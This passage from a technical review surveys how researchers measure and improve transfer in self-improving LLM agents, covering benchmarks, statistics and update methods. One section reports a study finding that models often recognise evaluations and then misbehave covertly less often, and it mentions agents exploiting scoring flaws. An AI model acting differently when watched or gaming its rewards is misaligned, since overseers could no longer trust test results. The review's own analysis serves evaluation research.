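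Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an environment where the agent has already trained:

backward transfer to j = a(T, j) − a(j, j)

Averaging over the environments gives one figure for each:

FWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j)], for j from 2 to T

BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], for j from 1 to T − 1

Chen and colleagues call negative forward transfer "interference", and negative backward transfer is forgetting. When Xi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, forward transfer to ALFWorld was −2.4 points and backward transfer to WebShop was −0.5.

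Retention differs from backward transfer because it compares two sets of tasks at one point in time, not the same tasks at two points.

Backward transfer near zero is a good result only if the agent had learned something worth keeping. Several methods in the study by Lin and colleagues led to little forgetting but also little gain. A report should therefore give the gain from training in each environment, a(j, j) − a(0, j), alongside both kinds of transfer. It should also subtract any change in an agent that does no learning.

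### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a new skill raises an agent's success rate on its training tasks from 40% to 60%. The agent also attempts each of 200 held-out tasks once without the skill and once with it. It succeeds on 84 (42%) without the skill and 92 (46%) with it.

| | Solved with the skill | Failed with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the skill | 72 | 12 |
| Failed without the skill | 20 | 96 |

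The skill repaired 20 tasks and broke 12. The gains and the retention, in percentage points, are

training gain = 60 − 40 = 20

held-out gain = 46 − 42 = 4

retention = 4 − 20 = −16

To judge whether the held-out gain could be luck, an exact paired test (McNemar's test) looks only at the 32 tasks whose result changed. If the skill made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go from failure to success as the other way round, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is

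p = 2 × [C(32, 20) + C(32, 21) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²

= 2 × 462,411,533 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.22

A skill with no effect would produce a split this uneven more than one time in five, so the gain is not clearly distinguishable from zero. With 32 changed tasks, p falls below 0.05 only if the skill repairs at least 23 of them.

This doesn't show that the skill is useless. An approximate 95% interval for the held-out gain is

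4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(32 − 8²/200) / 200 = 4 ± 5.5

or from −1.5 to +9.5 points. Even the top of this range is less than half of the 20-point training gain, so there is better evidence that the gain shrank than that any of it survived. If the skill really repairs 10% of tasks and breaks 6%, an experimenter would need about 780 held-out tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Many of the test sets described so far have fewer than 100.

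The calculation also treats the skill as fixed. A second run of the same learning method would produce a different skill, and testing the first skill on more held-out tasks would not show how good the second one is.

### Testing where relevant experience exists

An agent can do badly on held-out tasks because nothing in its training was relevant to them. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) excludes this explanation by matching test tasks to training tasks. The researchers extracted 170 reusable procedures from the logs of agents at work, such as ways to search, debug or check a result. Each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one procedure with a training task, but no test task is among the 528 training tasks. The tasks cover web research, algorithmic programming, software engineering and office work. The score is the average difference in performance between the agent with learning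 and the same agent without it. This measures forward transfer after a single stage of learning.

The tests covered GEPA, ReasoningBank and Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case for each new task. Combining these three methods with two harnesses, three backbones and four kinds of work gave 72 results, each averaged over three runs. In 17 of them, the agent with learning did worse than the agent without it.

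Memento had by far the largest loss. On software engineering tasks, with Qwen3.5-27B in a harness called Nanobot, it cut success by 36.3 points, from 45.8% to 9.5%. The researchers attribute this to the way Memento chooses cases, since tasks with similar wording can need quite different solutions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Memento raised success by 2.9 points with the same model and test tasks in another harness, OpenClaw. Each harness had collected its own past cases, so the loss may come from the particular cases Nanobot collected or from how it used them.

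For comparison, the researchers also wrote skills from the training tasks and used the benchmark's own labels to match them to test tasks. These skills raised the score in all 24 combinations of harness, backbone and kind of work. The training tasks evidently contained useful lessons, and the automatic methods either failed to extract them or matched them to the wrong tasks. An agent in real use would not have these labels, because they depend on an analysis of the test tasks.

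EvoAgentBench is a good test of whether an agent can find and reuse relevant experience, but it doesn't test what happens when old experience is irrelevant, because training provides relevant experience for every test task. It also doesn't measure backward transfer, and it keeps the same tools and harness from training to test. The selection favoured test tasks with room for improvement, so the gains would probably be smaller on a random sample.

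### Cost as a sign of learning

Learning can lead an agent to use fewer tokens without making it more successful, so *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures both. In some sequences, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants that need the same steps but involve, say, a different file or website. An agent that uses fewer tokens only on exact repeats has probably memorised one path. If the reduction continues on the variants, it has learned something more general. Other sequences put three unrelated tasks between two attempts at a task, to test whether the reduction lasts.

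The table gives average use in thousands of tokens on the easy tasks for two of the five agents they tested.

| Agent | First attempt | Second | Third | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,058.5 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 | 96.7% |

The success rates are almost the same, so a test that measured only success would miss a large difference in resource use. GenericAgent's resource use fell by 68% over the three repeats, but more than half of that reduction had disappeared by the second variant.

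Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as hardly learning, because its median change across tasks was close to zero. But its mean use fell by 41% from the first attempt to the third, so its use must have dropped substantially on some tasks where it had been high. Their sequences with interruptions provide better evidence against OpenClaw. After three unrelated tasks, its median use was 13.1% lower on an exact repeat but 22.2% higher on a variant, as one would expect if it had memorised a path.

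SEA-Eval compares each agent with its own first attempt rather than with a copy whose memory is wiped before every task, so some of the savings could come from chance or from cached prompts that make repeated text cheaper. The variants change the details of a task but not its steps, so they test only a mild form of transfer. The "stability" scores are described as the change in token use after unrelated tasks, but the published values equal the change from the second to the third uninterrupted repeat, or from one variant to the next.

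### Following one ability through later learning

Testing the same ability repeatedly while an agent learns can show when the ability appeared and whether later learning damaged it, which a single score at the end can't. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark for this, EvoPathBench, in which the agent trades in simulated markets based on data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The researchers test a frozen copy of the agent before the first of five learning episodes and after each episode. The score is the agent's return minus penalties for breaking risk limits.

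The 1,800 sequences have five episodes each and come in three types. In the first, all five episodes are about the same kind of market, to test whether the agent learns anything general. In the second, two episodes about the same kind of market come before three unrelated ones, to test for forgetting. In the third, the market behaves one way for three episodes and the opposite way for the last two, to test whether the agent gives up a rule that no longer holds.

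In the test of general learning, some held-out episodes resemble the training ones, while others change how the agent sees the market or whom it trades against. SkillOpt beat the agent without learning by 0.763 points on similar episodes but fell 0.273 points below it on changed ones. SkillGrad, which revises a package of instructions after diagnosing each episode, showed the same pattern, gaining 0.555 points on similar episodes and losing 0.383 on changed ones. SkillBoost, which tries several rewrites of a skill and limits how much they worsen results on individual validation tasks, gained 1.597 points on similar episodes and 0.537 on changed ones. Switching off the stored skill lowered SkillBoost's held-out score by 1.238 points but barely changed SkillOpt's, so it is unclear whether SkillOpt's gain came from its skill.

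The benchmark also tests how well validation predicts performance on unseen episodes. At each update, the agent proposed one or more rewritten skills and tested them on validation tasks, and the researchers separately tested every proposal on unseen episodes. The two results agreed 56.9% of the time when the agent accepted updates freely and 55.8% of the time under stricter rules, which required a better average and limited the losses on individual tasks. A coin toss would have agreed 50% of the time if helpful and unhelpful proposals were about equally common.

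The stricter rules still halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The protection therefore came mostly from accepting fewer changes rather than from better predictions. Validation scores this unreliable are a strong reason to keep a separate final test.

All six kinds of market in the process-level tests are trading tasks with the same type of order form, so doing well on the changed episodes does not show that an agent could use its skill in a web shop. The agent also gets only five updates, and it changes only its stored text, not its weights. On the reversed markets, no method's improvement remained statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

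### Different runs and different task orders

An agent that learns as it works builds each lesson on earlier results, so a lucky success near the start can affect everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two memory methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They used GPT-5-mini on three collections of web tasks and ran every experiment three times.

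On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The spread between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, smaller in five and unchanged in two. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, and both memory methods are compared with the same runs without memory, but the evidence that memory increases the spread is fairly convincing.

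In one case, they traced the differences to a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, the agent used a formula for the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. The formula occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent stored it as a strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks, even though the website could calculate real routes. To test whether the stored strategy causes part of the variation, one could delete it from memory and rerun the later tasks, as in step 7.

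Task order mattered more. With WebArena's tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With the tasks shuffled, it scored 4.5 points below. Ye and colleagues found that the usual order tends to start with easy tasks. In two of the three sets of tasks they charted, the agent without memory solved about 75% at first and fewer than 40% later. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its memory with lessons from successes, which Zhao and colleagues found more useful than lessons from failures. This may explain the advantage of the usual order, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

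The researchers suspected that much of the harm in shuffled orders came from advice the agent could not follow in its environment, such as using a programming interface when it could only click through web pages. When they gave the memory writer more information about the environment, the errors and the scoring, ReasoningBank's score in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. The agent without memory scored 54.8%, so unsuitable advice accounts for only part of the loss.

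Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of order by giving the agent the same five learning episodes in three sequences. The table shows the final gain over the agent without learning. The Consolidated Memory method stores a rule only after two episodes support it.

| Method | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.479 | +2.355 | +2.355 |
| SkillOpt | +5.615 | −3.852 | +0.906 |
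| SkillBoost | −0.205 | +5.887 | +0.616 |

A different method comes first in each order. Anyone who used a single order could have recommended any of the three.

To judge a learning method rather than a single skill, an experimenter has to repeat the learning as well as the final test. Lin and colleagues tested one finished SkillBoost skill 50 times on each of two episodes. It beat the agent without learning in 43 runs on a familiar kind of episode and did worse in 48 runs on a changed one. The loss on the changed episode is therefore reliable for that skill, but SkillBoost's average result on changed episodes was a gain.

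### Contaminated tests and selection on the test set

A test is contaminated if the agent has already seen its tasks or answers, either in the backbone model's original training data or in the agent's own stored memory. Gao, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their backbones may have seen some of the benchmark's source tasks. They argue that this changes the absolute scores but not the comparison between methods, since every method uses the same backbone. That is mostly right, but contamination can still hide real differences between methods, because a learning method can't improve the result on a task the backbone already answers correctly.

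Newly written tasks are the best protection against memorized answers. Lin and colleagues generate their market episodes by computer, and they chose trading partly because financial market data is rare in the text that language models learn from. If only old tasks are available, changing their names and numbers can reveal that an agent relies on memory, as long as the difficulty stays the same.

Choosing the best of several versions by their test scores is a subtler mistake. In the worked example, if a useless skill repaired or broke 32 of the 200 tasks at random, its measured gain would have a standard error of 100 × √32/200, or about 2.8 points. If someone tested ten such skills and kept the best, its measured gain would average about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.4 points, assuming independent errors. This is slightly more than the 4-point gain in the example. An experimenter who tries ten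 skills should choose between them on validation tasks and run only the winner on the final test.

### Averages that hide losses

A higher average score can hide serious losses on particular tasks. During one update in the study by Lin and colleagues, SkillBoost evaluated a rewritten skill that raised the average validation score by 1.738 points. The skill gained 5.292 points on earlier tasks but lost 8.924 on the newest one, which came from a market whose behaviour had just reversed. SkillBoost rejected the skill because it exceeded the limit on individual losses. A method that checked only the average would have adopted the skill, even though it was suited to the market's earlier behaviour.

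Averages over time have the same weakness. SkillOpt's performance fell after unrelated learning in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than that of the agent that learned nothing. But its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 points in the worst tenth of cases, compared with the other agent's 7.5. A user who depends on one of those abilities would care more about the size of a loss than about how rare it is.

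An average can also mix training and test tasks, as results from Wang and colleagues show. They evolved 16 agents, using four methods and two harnesses on banking and computer-terminal tasks, and gave each final agent eight attempts at every task. One banking agent, produced by HyperAgents, succeeded in 32.6% of attempts, up from 27.4%. Training tasks contributed 3.6 points of this 5.2-point gain, validation tasks 1.7 and test tasks −0.1, so the whole improvement came from tasks that had guided the agent's evolution.

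The same agent solved 13 tasks that the original had never solved in eight attempts, and failed all eight attempts at 10 tasks that the original had solved at least once. All 16 evolved agents gained some tasks and lost others. Some of these gains and losses would occur by chance even if the agent had not changed. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing it eight times in a row. If an unchanged agent made two sets of eight attempts at 40 such tasks, it would appear to gain about 10 and lose about 10. A second set of attempts by the original agent would show how many losses to expect by chance.

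An evolved agent can look better or worse than the original depending on how success is measured. Wang and colleagues took the four agents that had evolved on terminal tasks in a harness called MiniSWE and tested them on a different programming benchmark. All four had a lower average success rate than the original agent, but three solved more tasks than it did at least once in eight attempts. The evolved agents might therefore suit an owner who can run each task several times and recognise a correct result, but not one who needs the first attempt to work.

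### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less common. Tests of conduct can therefore overstate how well an agent will behave in ordinary use.

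EvoAgentBench, SEA-Eval and EvoPathBench do not measure whether an agent recognises that it is being tested. This awareness probably affects whether an agent refuses a harmful request or exploits a flaw in its scoring more than whether it fills in a spreadsheet correctly. Making the test look like ordinary work should help, as should checking the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.

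## How training and updating can be changed to improve transfer

Researchers have tried to improve transfer by training agents in more environments, changing what an environment shows during training, and choosing more carefully what an agent stores. Many of these methods raise scores on new tasks. But few experiments test the finished agent in an environment where it never learned, so the evidence that these methods reduce environment-specific bias is weaker than the reported gains suggest.

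### Training in several environments

In the video game CoinRun, training on more levels helped agents cope with new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared agents trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels clearly overfitted, and even those trained on 16,000 still did better on their training levels than on new ones. But more levels help only if they vary the feature that the agent would otherwise depend on, and the coin's position never changed.

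Xi and colleagues tested whether training in a second environment improves transfer. They took a 7B model that had finished training in one of their five environments and trained it further in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Each pair left three environments that the model had never trained in, giving 60 results. On average, the models scored 3.8 points above the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. In 20 of the 60 results, they scored below the untrained model. The second environment and the extra training it involved therefore added almost nothing to average transfer.

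Results for individual pairs varied widely around the average. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the other three environments by 15 points on average, the best result of any pair. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7, the largest loss among the 60 results, even though training in either environment alone had raised that score. Single training runs can't show how much of this variation is chance, but they don't support the idea that two environments that help separately must also help together.

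The order of training also mattered. The model scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld when it trained on BabyAI before SearchQA than when it trained in the reverse order, but it scored 10.7 points lower in WebShop. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI, which gives detailed feedback, creates a sequence from easy to hard, but this doesn't explain the WebShop result.

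The harm from training in BabyAI persisted in most of these sequences. The table gives WebShop scores for models that never trained in WebShop. The untrained model scored 28.6, and the model trained only in BabyAI scored 10.3.

| Other training environment | Without BabyAI | BabyAI added second | BabyAI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 44.4 | 33.7 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
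| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 25.7 | 13.6 |

Adding BabyAI lowered the score in all six cases, and in four of them the model scored lower than it had before any training. SearchQA gave the best protection. Training in WebShop itself recovered nearly all of the loss. A model trained in BabyAI and then WebShop reached 83.6, compared with 86.5 for one trained in WebShop alone. An owner who knows where the agent will work can therefore train it there last, but this doesn't help with unanticipated environments.

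Sequential training was better at preserving old abilities than at creating general ones. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by an average of 2.0 points, with a largest drop of 9.3. Xi and colleagues say that the sequentially trained model matches or outperforms a model trained only in the second environment, but in their final scores it is behind in 15 of 20 pairs and by 2.3 points on average.

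Models trained in all five environments ended with similar scores whether they trained on one environment after another or on a random mixture of tasks, though there was noticeable forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Neither approach could measure transfer to an unseen environment, because all five were in the training set. Training on four environments and testing on the fifth, with each left out in turn, would measure this but take about five times as much compute as one mixed run.

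### Whether one way of learning suits every environment

Even if a lesson from one environment is useless in another, the same method of learning might work in both. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a system that writes environments automatically. A language model turns a theme into a specification, then coding agents write the program and repair it until it runs. The program has separate layers for the rules, the information available to the agent, and how that information looks, so a designer can change an environment's rules and appearance independently. Some of the environments use deliberately misleading wording, so that poison restores health and water reduces it.

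Each environment cost an average of $4.12 to produce. Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed the automatic checks, and the researchers chose 36 of these. One check discarded any environment where GPT-4o-mini consistently outscored DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, assuming its rewards must be close to random. This check could also remove environments that would be useful for studying bias because a stronger model's knowledge of the ordinary world misleads it there.

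Zhang and colleagues compared eight learning methods, one for each combination of two rules for choosing which version of the agent to improve, two kinds of feedback for the model that edits it, and two parts of the agent to edit. Methods that gained about 8 points on six of the environments gained only about 3 on all 36. If the six kept their 8-point gain, the other 30 gained about 2 points on average. The drop may be due to how the six differ from the rest rather than to the number of environments.

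Choosing a different method for each environment improved performance substantially, although adding more methods to choose from brought diminishing returns. This approach needs some trial learning in each new environment. It also needs separate tasks for choosing the method and measuring the result, because the best of eight scores is partly luck.

### Learning to learn from one environment or two

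In *FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns how to run the learning process. A coding agent, the evolver, improves the harness of a second agent, the worker. The evolver follows written instructions, called an evolution skill, including which tasks to try, how often to repeat a test and when to return to an earlier version. An outer evolver then rewrites this skill. It judges each candidate version of the skill by running complete rounds of improvement with it and examining the workers they produce.

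To test transfer, Kong and colleagues froze each finished evolution skill and moved only that skill to another environment, where an evolver used it with a fresh worker. The evolver still learned from practice tasks there, so the test measures whether a way of learning transfers, not whether the worker can perform well without new practice.

The four environments were τ³-bench (bank customer service), ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer-terminal tasks). The table shows mean scores on held-out tasks, and bold marks the environments each skill came from. Every search started from the seed, a short handwritten skill.

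| Evolution skill learned from | τ³-bench | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, no learning | 33.3 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 81.4 |
| τ³-bench | **47.1** | 64.3 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 44.8 | **59.8** | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| τ³-bench and Terminal-Bench | **46.0** | 58.0 | 66.9 | **82.5** |

The two skills trained on one environment each led to worse results than the seed on Terminal-Bench, while the skill trained jointly on two environments beat the seed everywhere. Kong and colleagues conclude that more diverse environments can produce a more robust evolver. But Terminal-Bench was one of the joint skill's training environments. On ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which were new to both skills, the skill trained only on τ³-bench beat the joint skill by 6.3 and 4.1 points. The joint search also had to divide its 24 hours between two environments, so it may have learned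 less from each.

The differences on Terminal-Bench are small too. With 61 held-out tasks, the joint skill's 1.1-point lead over the seed is less than one task per run. A skill learned from Terminal-Bench alone scored 83.1 there. Each skill came from a single search, and each score averages three runs that only retested the finished worker, so another search could easily change the ranking.

Kong and colleagues also asked a language model to improve the seed skill without seeing any results. This rewritten skill scored 56.8 on ARC-AGI-2 and 64.5 on ARC-AGI-3, the two new environments. The joint skill beat it by only 1.2 and 2.4 points, while the skill from τ³-bench beat it by 7.5 and 6.5. The τ³-bench skill is therefore better evidence that experience of running improvements can transfer, perhaps because its learned instructions concern problems that arise in any environment, such as noisy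 measurements and failed attempts.

The method requires a lot of computing time and a capable evolver. The outer search took 24 hours on five machines, and each use of a finished skill took up to 12 hours on a 128-processor machine. On τ³-bench, a search run by Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the worker's score on the practice tasks from 35.0 to 52.2, but its held-out score fell from 33.3 to 32.2. A search run by Claude Opus 4.8 reached almost the same practice score, 51.5, and raised the held-out score to 51.7. Whether the gain carried over therefore depended on the evolver and could not be predicted from the practice scores.

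### Changing the environment during training

A designer can also change the environment during training, either by writing new tasks around the agent's current failures or by raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule. With GRPO, the model learns only from tasks that it solves on some attempts and not on others, so tasks aimed at current weaknesses should waste fewer attempts, provided the agent can sometimes solve them. A fixed schedule avoids adapting to the quirks of one agent but may spend time on tasks that are too easy or too hard. Neither approach protects against environment-specific bias if every new task keeps the same commands, observation format and verifier.

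Another option is to give the agent extra help and later take it away. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, compared two kinds of help. Action guidance suggests the next step, such as entering the laboratory at the start of a conductivity experiment. Observation enrichment adds information about the current state, for example that part of a circuit still has no power. In a preliminary experiment in ScienceWorld, action guidance worked best early in training and early in each attempt, and observation enrichment worked best later in both.

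In the main experiments, the environment offered action guidance during the first 100 training steps and observation enrichment during the next 100. It gave this help with a probability of 0.5, so the model also practised without it. All tests used the ordinary environment without help. The researchers used both ScienceWorld and function-calling requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, some of which lack a detail that the agent has to ask for.

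The table gives scores for two sizes of the Qwen3 model after ordinary training and after training with help. DAPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO.

| Algorithm | ScienceWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 8B | Missing details, 4B | Missing details, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.9 → 34.4 | 43.8 → 49.2 | 32 → 30 | 37 → 38 |
| DAPO | 34.4 → 39.1 | 50.0 → 51.6 | 41 → 34 | 34 → 34 |
| GSPO | 34.4 → 39.8 | 53.9 → 60.9 | 25 → 22 | 27 → 34 |

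The help improved all six ScienceWorld results, by 4.9 points on average, and these gains remained after it was removed. The average gain across all tests in both environments was 2.8 points. Yuan and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported its highest score, which favours whichever run fluctuates more. The comparison would be cleaner if they had fixed the number of training steps in advance.

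On requests with missing details, all three 4B models did worse after training with help. Yuan and colleagues suspect that constant guidance made these models too ready to follow cues and carry out requests they should have questioned, which would be an environment-specific bias created by the help. But none of the three 8B models did worse, and one gained 7 points. On requests for which no suitable function was available, where models should also hold back, the 4B models improved by 6 to 9 points, while two of the three 8B models did worse, falling from 52 to 48 with GRPO and from 41 to 40 with GSPO. The evidence is therefore mixed, because both model sizes show some sign of dependence on the help, but on different types of request.

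Yuan and colleagues also tested what the models had absorbed. During training, some file commands returned the current folder's location as well as their usual output. Later, without any help, the trained models increasingly predicted that the location would appear. The researchers take this as evidence that the models internalised the added information. Keeping track of the current folder is useful, but the ordinary environment never displays it in this way, so the models also learned a false expectation about what they will see.

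Giving hints to only some attempts in a group can distort RL, because GRPO would credit an attempt's actions for a success that came from the hint. ScienceWorld scores rose steadily when every attempt in a group got the same hint in the same situation, but swung sharply when hints varied within a group.

Someone has to design suitable help for each environment. In AppWorld, a harder collection of tasks involving several apps, models given help still never earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues also tested each model, without the help, only in the environment where it had trained, so it is unknown whether the help improves or worsens performance in a different environment. Liu and colleagues instead made observations harder to use by adding irrelevant text, and there is at least some evidence that this improves performance in other environments.

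### Keeping an update only if it helps on separate tasks

An agent that stores text can test every change before adopting it. RSEA, the method in Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, keeps a short text with a general strategy, a list of skills and some step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent attempts practice tasks with its current text, and the same model rewrites the whole text based on the results. The agent then tries the new text on separate validation tasks.

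RSEA uses the validation score for two decisions. A new text becomes the starting point for the next round if it scores at least as well as the current one, so the search can move between texts with equal scores. It becomes the saved version only if it beats the best score so far, which is initially the score of the agent with no text. If no text beats that initial score, RSEA returns an empty text, which leaves the agent unchanged.

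Nguyen and colleagues ran the method separately on four benchmarks. On ALFWorld, with a 7B model, it raised the success rate from 64.6% to 69.3%. On WebShop, with a larger model, every rewritten text lowered the validation score, so the final text was empty. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works and never checks them on separate tasks, reached 70.7% on ALFWorld but scored 0.136 on WebShop, compared with 0.429 for the plain agent. The validation check evidently prevented some harm on WebShop.

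The evidence is less clear for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the validation check matters more than what the agent stores. AWM has no such check, yet it did best on WebShop, with a score of 0.460, and on τ-bench, where it solved 51.7% of tasks, compared with 40.0% for RSEA and 41.7% for the plain agent. On ALFWorld, the researchers also ran RSEA without separate validation tasks, choosing the final text by its score on the practice tasks. That text scored 100% in practice and 66.7% in the test. They stress this 33-point drop, but the fairer comparison is with the full method, which scored 67.3% on the same test, 0.6 points higher than the version without the check.

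Nguyen and colleagues call the procedure "monotone-safe", but the guarantee covers only the measured validation score. Suppose a new text lowers the true success rate from 65% to 60%. If the agent makes independent attempts at 15 validation tasks with each version, the worse text will score higher about a third of the time. With 200 tasks, this still happens about 14% of the time. Trying several texts makes such a mistake more likely. Lin and colleagues also found that validation results predicted performance on unseen episodes only slightly better than a coin toss.

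More validation tasks would reduce this problem but would not reveal environment-specific bias, because the validation tasks came from the same benchmark as the practice tasks, with the same interface and scoring. For the same reason, held-out selection can't replace measures against reward hacking. Screening for environment-specific bias would require some validation tasks from altered environments, which Nguyen and colleagues did not try. They tested each text only on the benchmark it came from.

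The check takes fairly little compute. On τ-bench, rewriting and selection took 190 model calls in total, and the final text adds at most a few hundred tokens to each task.

### Limiting how far an update can move

A validation check accepts or rejects a finished update. Capability-preserving evolution instead discourages harmful changes while the agent is making the update. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, write the objective as

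L_new(R) + λΩ(R, R_old)

where R is whatever the agent can change, such as its weights or skills. L_new is the loss on the new tasks, Ω measures how much the update disturbs what supported the old ones, and λ sets the importance of avoiding this. With λ at zero, the agent considers only the new tasks.

For model weights, the penalty is

Ω = ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is one weight and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Learning therefore shifts towards weights that matter little for the old tasks. The KL penalty in GRPO also limits change, but it doesn't estimate which weights matter.

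Yu, Yuan and colleagues analyze the effect of increasing λ, assuming small changes around a state that already suits the old tasks. When λ is large, doubling it cuts their upper limit on forgetting to about a quarter but also roughly halves the size of the update, so part of the reduction in forgetting comes from the agent learning less.

Written instructions have no numerical weights, so the method must protect them in another way. In an experiment on τ²-Bench, the researchers first built a workflow on simple customer-service tasks. An optimiser model then revised it after failures on complex ones, either freely or with reminders from the original workflow. The reminders listed the workflow's main objectives, its required output format and the failures it had learned to avoid. The table gives average success rates in percent over the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

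| Optimiser | Simple tasks, free revision | Simple tasks, with reminders | Complex tasks, free revision | Complex tasks, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8 | 52.8 | 23.9 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.8 | 55.7 | 22.8 | 26.7 |

The reminders helped on both kinds of task, so the agent did not have to give up new learning to preserve the old. They also kept the workflow shorter than free revision did, which tended to add one validation step after another. Each added step probably made sense after a particular failure, but together they made the workflow reject unusual but valid actions and abandon tasks it could still have finished.

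The test sets appear to be small. The percentages for simple tasks match sets of 14, 30 and 24 tasks. If the sets are that size, the 11-point gain with GPT-5.1 comes from eight more successes in 68 tasks. The GPT-5.1 gain on complex tasks comes mostly from retail, where success rose from 20.3% to 45.3%. Success on the airline tasks stayed at 37.5%.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues also report better retention when agents evolve their skills, weights or memories. In their skill experiments, an agent with a limited store normally loses geometry skills as it moves on to number theory. The protected version merges related skills to make room.

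This method is designed to prevent forgetting, which limits its use against environment-specific bias. It preserves whatever worked on the old tasks, including habits that worked only there. If an agent has learned to click a "best match" badge, the penalty will make that habit harder to unlearn. The method also can't protect performance in an environment the agent has never encountered, because the agent has no experience for estimating what matters there.

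### Storing a guide instead of a finished skill

Skills overfit partly because the agent writes them for old tasks and then applies them to new ones. Piao and colleagues avoid this with Generalizable Skill Optimization, which stores a guide to writing skills. For each new task, a model uses the guide to write a new skill before the agent begins. A spreadsheet skill can then mention the columns of the current workbook, while the guide needs only advice on how to identify the columns that matter. FREEEvolve similarly stores a way of learning and leaves the details to be learned in each new environment.

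The guide itself improves through practice, so it needs an acceptance rule. The system compares results with the old and new guides on validation tasks and calculates

score = repairs − 2 × regressions

A repair is a task that changes from failure to success, and a regression is the reverse. An edit's score is the number of repairs minus twice the number of regressions. An edit that repairs five tasks and breaks two scores 5 − 2 × 2 = +1, so the system keeps it. An edit that repairs four and breaks three scores 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so the system rejects it even though it would raise the average success rate.

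Counting each regression twice also filters out more noise. If a useless edit changes the results of ten tasks at random, it has a 38% chance of repairing more than it breaks. To get a positive score under the stricter rule, it must repair at least seven of the ten, which happens 17% of the time. However, the system will also reject some edits that help.

The method beat the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points on the six benchmarks that Piao and colleagues used. The comparison is uneven because the method gets help at test time that an agent with an ordinary stored skill does not: an extra model call to write the skill, checks on the agent's output, and sometimes another attempt if the checks find a problem.

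Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that retries can improve performance substantially. On ALFWorld, the plain agent succeeded in 64.6% of tasks. Letting it reflect on its failures and try again, without any evolved text, raised this to 76.4%, a gain more than twice as large as that from RSEA's evolved text. Retries may help less on the benchmarks of Piao and colleagues, where the agent depends on its own checks to notice a failure, but they could account for a good part of the lead.

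Giving every method the same checks, retries and number of model calls would show how much the guide contributes. A separate test should replace the improved guide with a plain instruction to write a skill for the current task, because writing a fresh skill may help even if the improvements to the guide do not. Both tests would still use the benchmarks' own environments. Testing whether a guide carries less environment-specific bias than a finished skill would require developing both in one environment and using them in another, such as developing them on spreadsheet tasks and then using them on a website.
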